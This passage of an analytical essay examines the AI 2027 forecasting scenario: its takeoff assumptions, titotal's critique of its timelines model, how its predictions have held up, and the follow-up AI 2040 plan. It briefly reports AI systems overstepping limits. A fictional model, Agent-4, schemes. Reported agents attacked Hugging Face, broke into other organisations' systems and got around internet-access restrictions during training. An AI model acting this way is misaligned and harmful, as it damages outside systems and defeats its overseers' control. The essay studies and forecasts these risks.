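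The scenario also shows how little time there would be to make decisions. With a multiplier of 50, algorithms advance each week by about as much as they would in a year at the normal pace. If the safety team, the company and the government need a month to agree on what the evidence means, algorithms could advance by four years' worth in the meantime. While the committee is judging Agent-4, the system is already working on its successor.

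Because AI 2027 tells its story in detail, it has to specify who monitors each model, who controls the monitors and what a government knows. Some of these choices would be easy to miss in a set of equations. For example, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity because it is the best available hacker. This protects the company from China but makes it depend on the model it has most reason to distrust.

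### What the detail costs

Every added detail makes a story less likely, though often more convincing. If a scenario depends on ten events and each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance. *AI 2027* has many more events than that, so the exact story was almost certain to be wrong in places. This is a reason to judge it by whether its main mechanisms are plausible rather than by whether the theft happens in February or the vote is 6–4.

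The AI Futures Project warned that the events of 2027 in its scenario could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. Taken literally, a year of the story could last anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The group also thought it very plausible that nobody would catch a model scheming as Agent-4 does. The October debate depends on that discovery, so the story could have gone differently even with the same capability curve.

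Writing several scenarios helps a reader avoid fixing on one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties to produce five contrasting futures. The two endings of *AI 2027* show less of the range of possible futures because they share every event until October 2027 and both assume very fast progress. A scenario with a superhuman coder in 2027, followed by a five-year shortage of compute for experiments, would have tested different plans.

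### Decisions that full-speed models leave out

The *AI 2027* story includes decisions about whether to slow AI development, but the simulations behind it do not. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* (2025), the supplement on when takeoff starts, assumes that neither governments nor AI companies slow development. The AI Futures Project's current forecasts make the same assumption.

In August and September 2026, the two leading companies slowed parts of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, reported on 31 August that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training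 environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

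These decisions are evidence that competition doesn't always prevent a pause. But they don't show that a company would stop in the scenario's October 2027 situation, because OpenAI and Anthropic were responding to incidents that had already happened, while OpenBrain has only indirect evidence of a fault. The real pauses were also short or partial, and OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 by 17 November.

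A pause of a given length gives up more progress as research speeds up. If research is moving at twice its earlier pace, a two-week halt to all research gives up what would once have been four weeks of progress. With a multiplier of 50, it gives up almost two years of algorithmic progress at the earlier pace. A company would therefore find it harder to stop late in takeoff if its rival kept going, even though the case for stopping might be stronger by then.

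Forecasters could include such decisions by giving each simulated month some chance of an incident that leads to a pause. As an invented example, suppose takeoff needs 12 months of active research, each of those months has a 10% chance of such an incident, and each pause lasts three months. Takeoff then lasts nearly 16 months on average, and only 28% of runs have no pause. Two companies' behaviour over two months is too little evidence to estimate the real values, but forecasters who leave pauses out are in effect assuming that their probability is zero.

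Delayed releases can instead make takeoff look slower than it is. If a company keeps using a model it has decided not to sell, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, its internal research continues while the capabilities of publicly released models level off.

### The main technical criticism

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal wrote the most detailed criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025). The critique examined the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive and concluded that the model's structure had little justification.

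The forecast extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes. Each forecaster gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a faster curve. On the faster curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029.

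titotal's main objection is that this date doesn't depend on how capable AI is now. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach a horizon of ten working years, the requirement that Lifland used. These are new calculations that leave out any speed-up from AI doing research.

| Starting horizon | Exponential growth | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
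| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Reducing the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the milestone by more than 13 years on the exponential curve but by only eight months on the superexponential curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The superexponential forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The original model gave no range for the 10% figure, although titotal found it to be one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland later added a range.

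AI 2027's timelines forecast argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, because long tasks need few extra skills. titotal doubts this, especially for language models, because there are far fewer examples of people completing very long tasks. The forecast also noted that task length had been doubling faster since 2024, but many different curves would fit a recent speed-up, including an exponential whose growth rate rose once. Another argument, about shrinking delays between training and release, supported the opposite conclusion, and Lifland agreed to remove it.

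Kokotajlo and Lifland thanked titotal with a $500 bounty and promised to fix most of the mistakes, but they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They defended publishing a flawed model on the grounds that people could see where the dates came from and others could improve it. In May 2025, Lifland had already revised the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, the same supplement on the scenario's website, which moved his dates somewhat later. He later said further changes in response to titotal might move them significantly. Mowshowitz's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* praised the critique and argued that publishing the model had made it possible.

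The defence is stronger against the charge that an explosion was made inevitable. The timelines model put more than half of its probability on curves that don't reach infinity at a finite date. In the takeoff model, the 80% interval for superintelligence extends past 2100, so at least a tenth of the runs hadn't reached it by then, even though every run began with a superhuman coder in March 2027. The scenario shows none of these runs, so someone who read only the story could easily think that the model always led to an explosion.

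titotal's argument does substantial damage to the model as independent evidence for 2027, but it leaves the takeoff supplement largely untouched, because titotal looked only at the starting date. The AI Futures Project's replacement model, as described earlier, at first put the automation of coding several years later. The forecasters' return to 2027 in November 2026 came from new evidence about the pace of research, so it doesn't show that the original curve was sound.

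### How the predictions have held up

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Its later estimates of the pace have been higher. If progress had stayed at 65% from the scenario's publication onwards, the superhuman coder would take about 35 months to arrive instead of 23, which would move it from March 2027 to about March 2028.

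The scenario has done well on some points. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting how quickly coding agents would take over in early 2026. Scott Alexander writes that blog, so this isn't an independent assessment, but the companies' figures on AI-written code support the claim.

In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by late 2026. Algorithms are assumed to account for about half of all progress, so the overall pace rises to about 1.5 times what it would be without AI. At face value, the 1.8-fold speed-up implied by METR's November estimate puts Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario. But the estimate is uncertain enough that the company could be behind it, and benchmark gains aren't the same as the kind of progress described in the scenario.

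We can't infer much from this about how fast takeoff will be, because that depends largely on other inputs, such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Suppose two worlds have the same record, including benchmark scores, until AI matches the median researcher. From there, people would need five more years to build AI that matches the best researcher in the first world, and ten in the second. The supplement's formula then gives about four months for the step from superhuman to superintelligent researcher in the first world, and eleven in the second.

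If takeoff also ran at 65% of the forecast pace, the supplement's ten months would become about sixteen. That difference is small compared with the range of 4 to 25 months that comes from one uncertain multiplier. A good forecasting record before automation is a reason to take the authors' judgement seriously, but takeoff would depend on parts of their model that events in 2025 could not test.

### A scenario written as a plan

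In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. The scenario describes what its authors think governments should do. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* says the story is told year by year from 2027, whereas *AI 2027* goes month by month.

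The year 2040 is therefore a policy target. Averaging it with the group's forecasts would treat the success of an international agreement as evidence about how hard it is to build superintelligence. The 2030 date is closer to a forecast, because it describes what the authors think would happen without the agreement.

In this scenario, the economy grows quickly even on a slower route to superintelligence. According to a footnote, the average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite strict limits on AI progress and robot production.

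The plan also has to be judged differently from *AI 2027*. It fails if governments could not realistically take the steps, or if the steps would not make AI safer. Governments doing something else would not by itself refute the plan, since it never predicted that they would follow it. One reader of the announcement objected that the plan assumes leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and thought it neglected the possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies.
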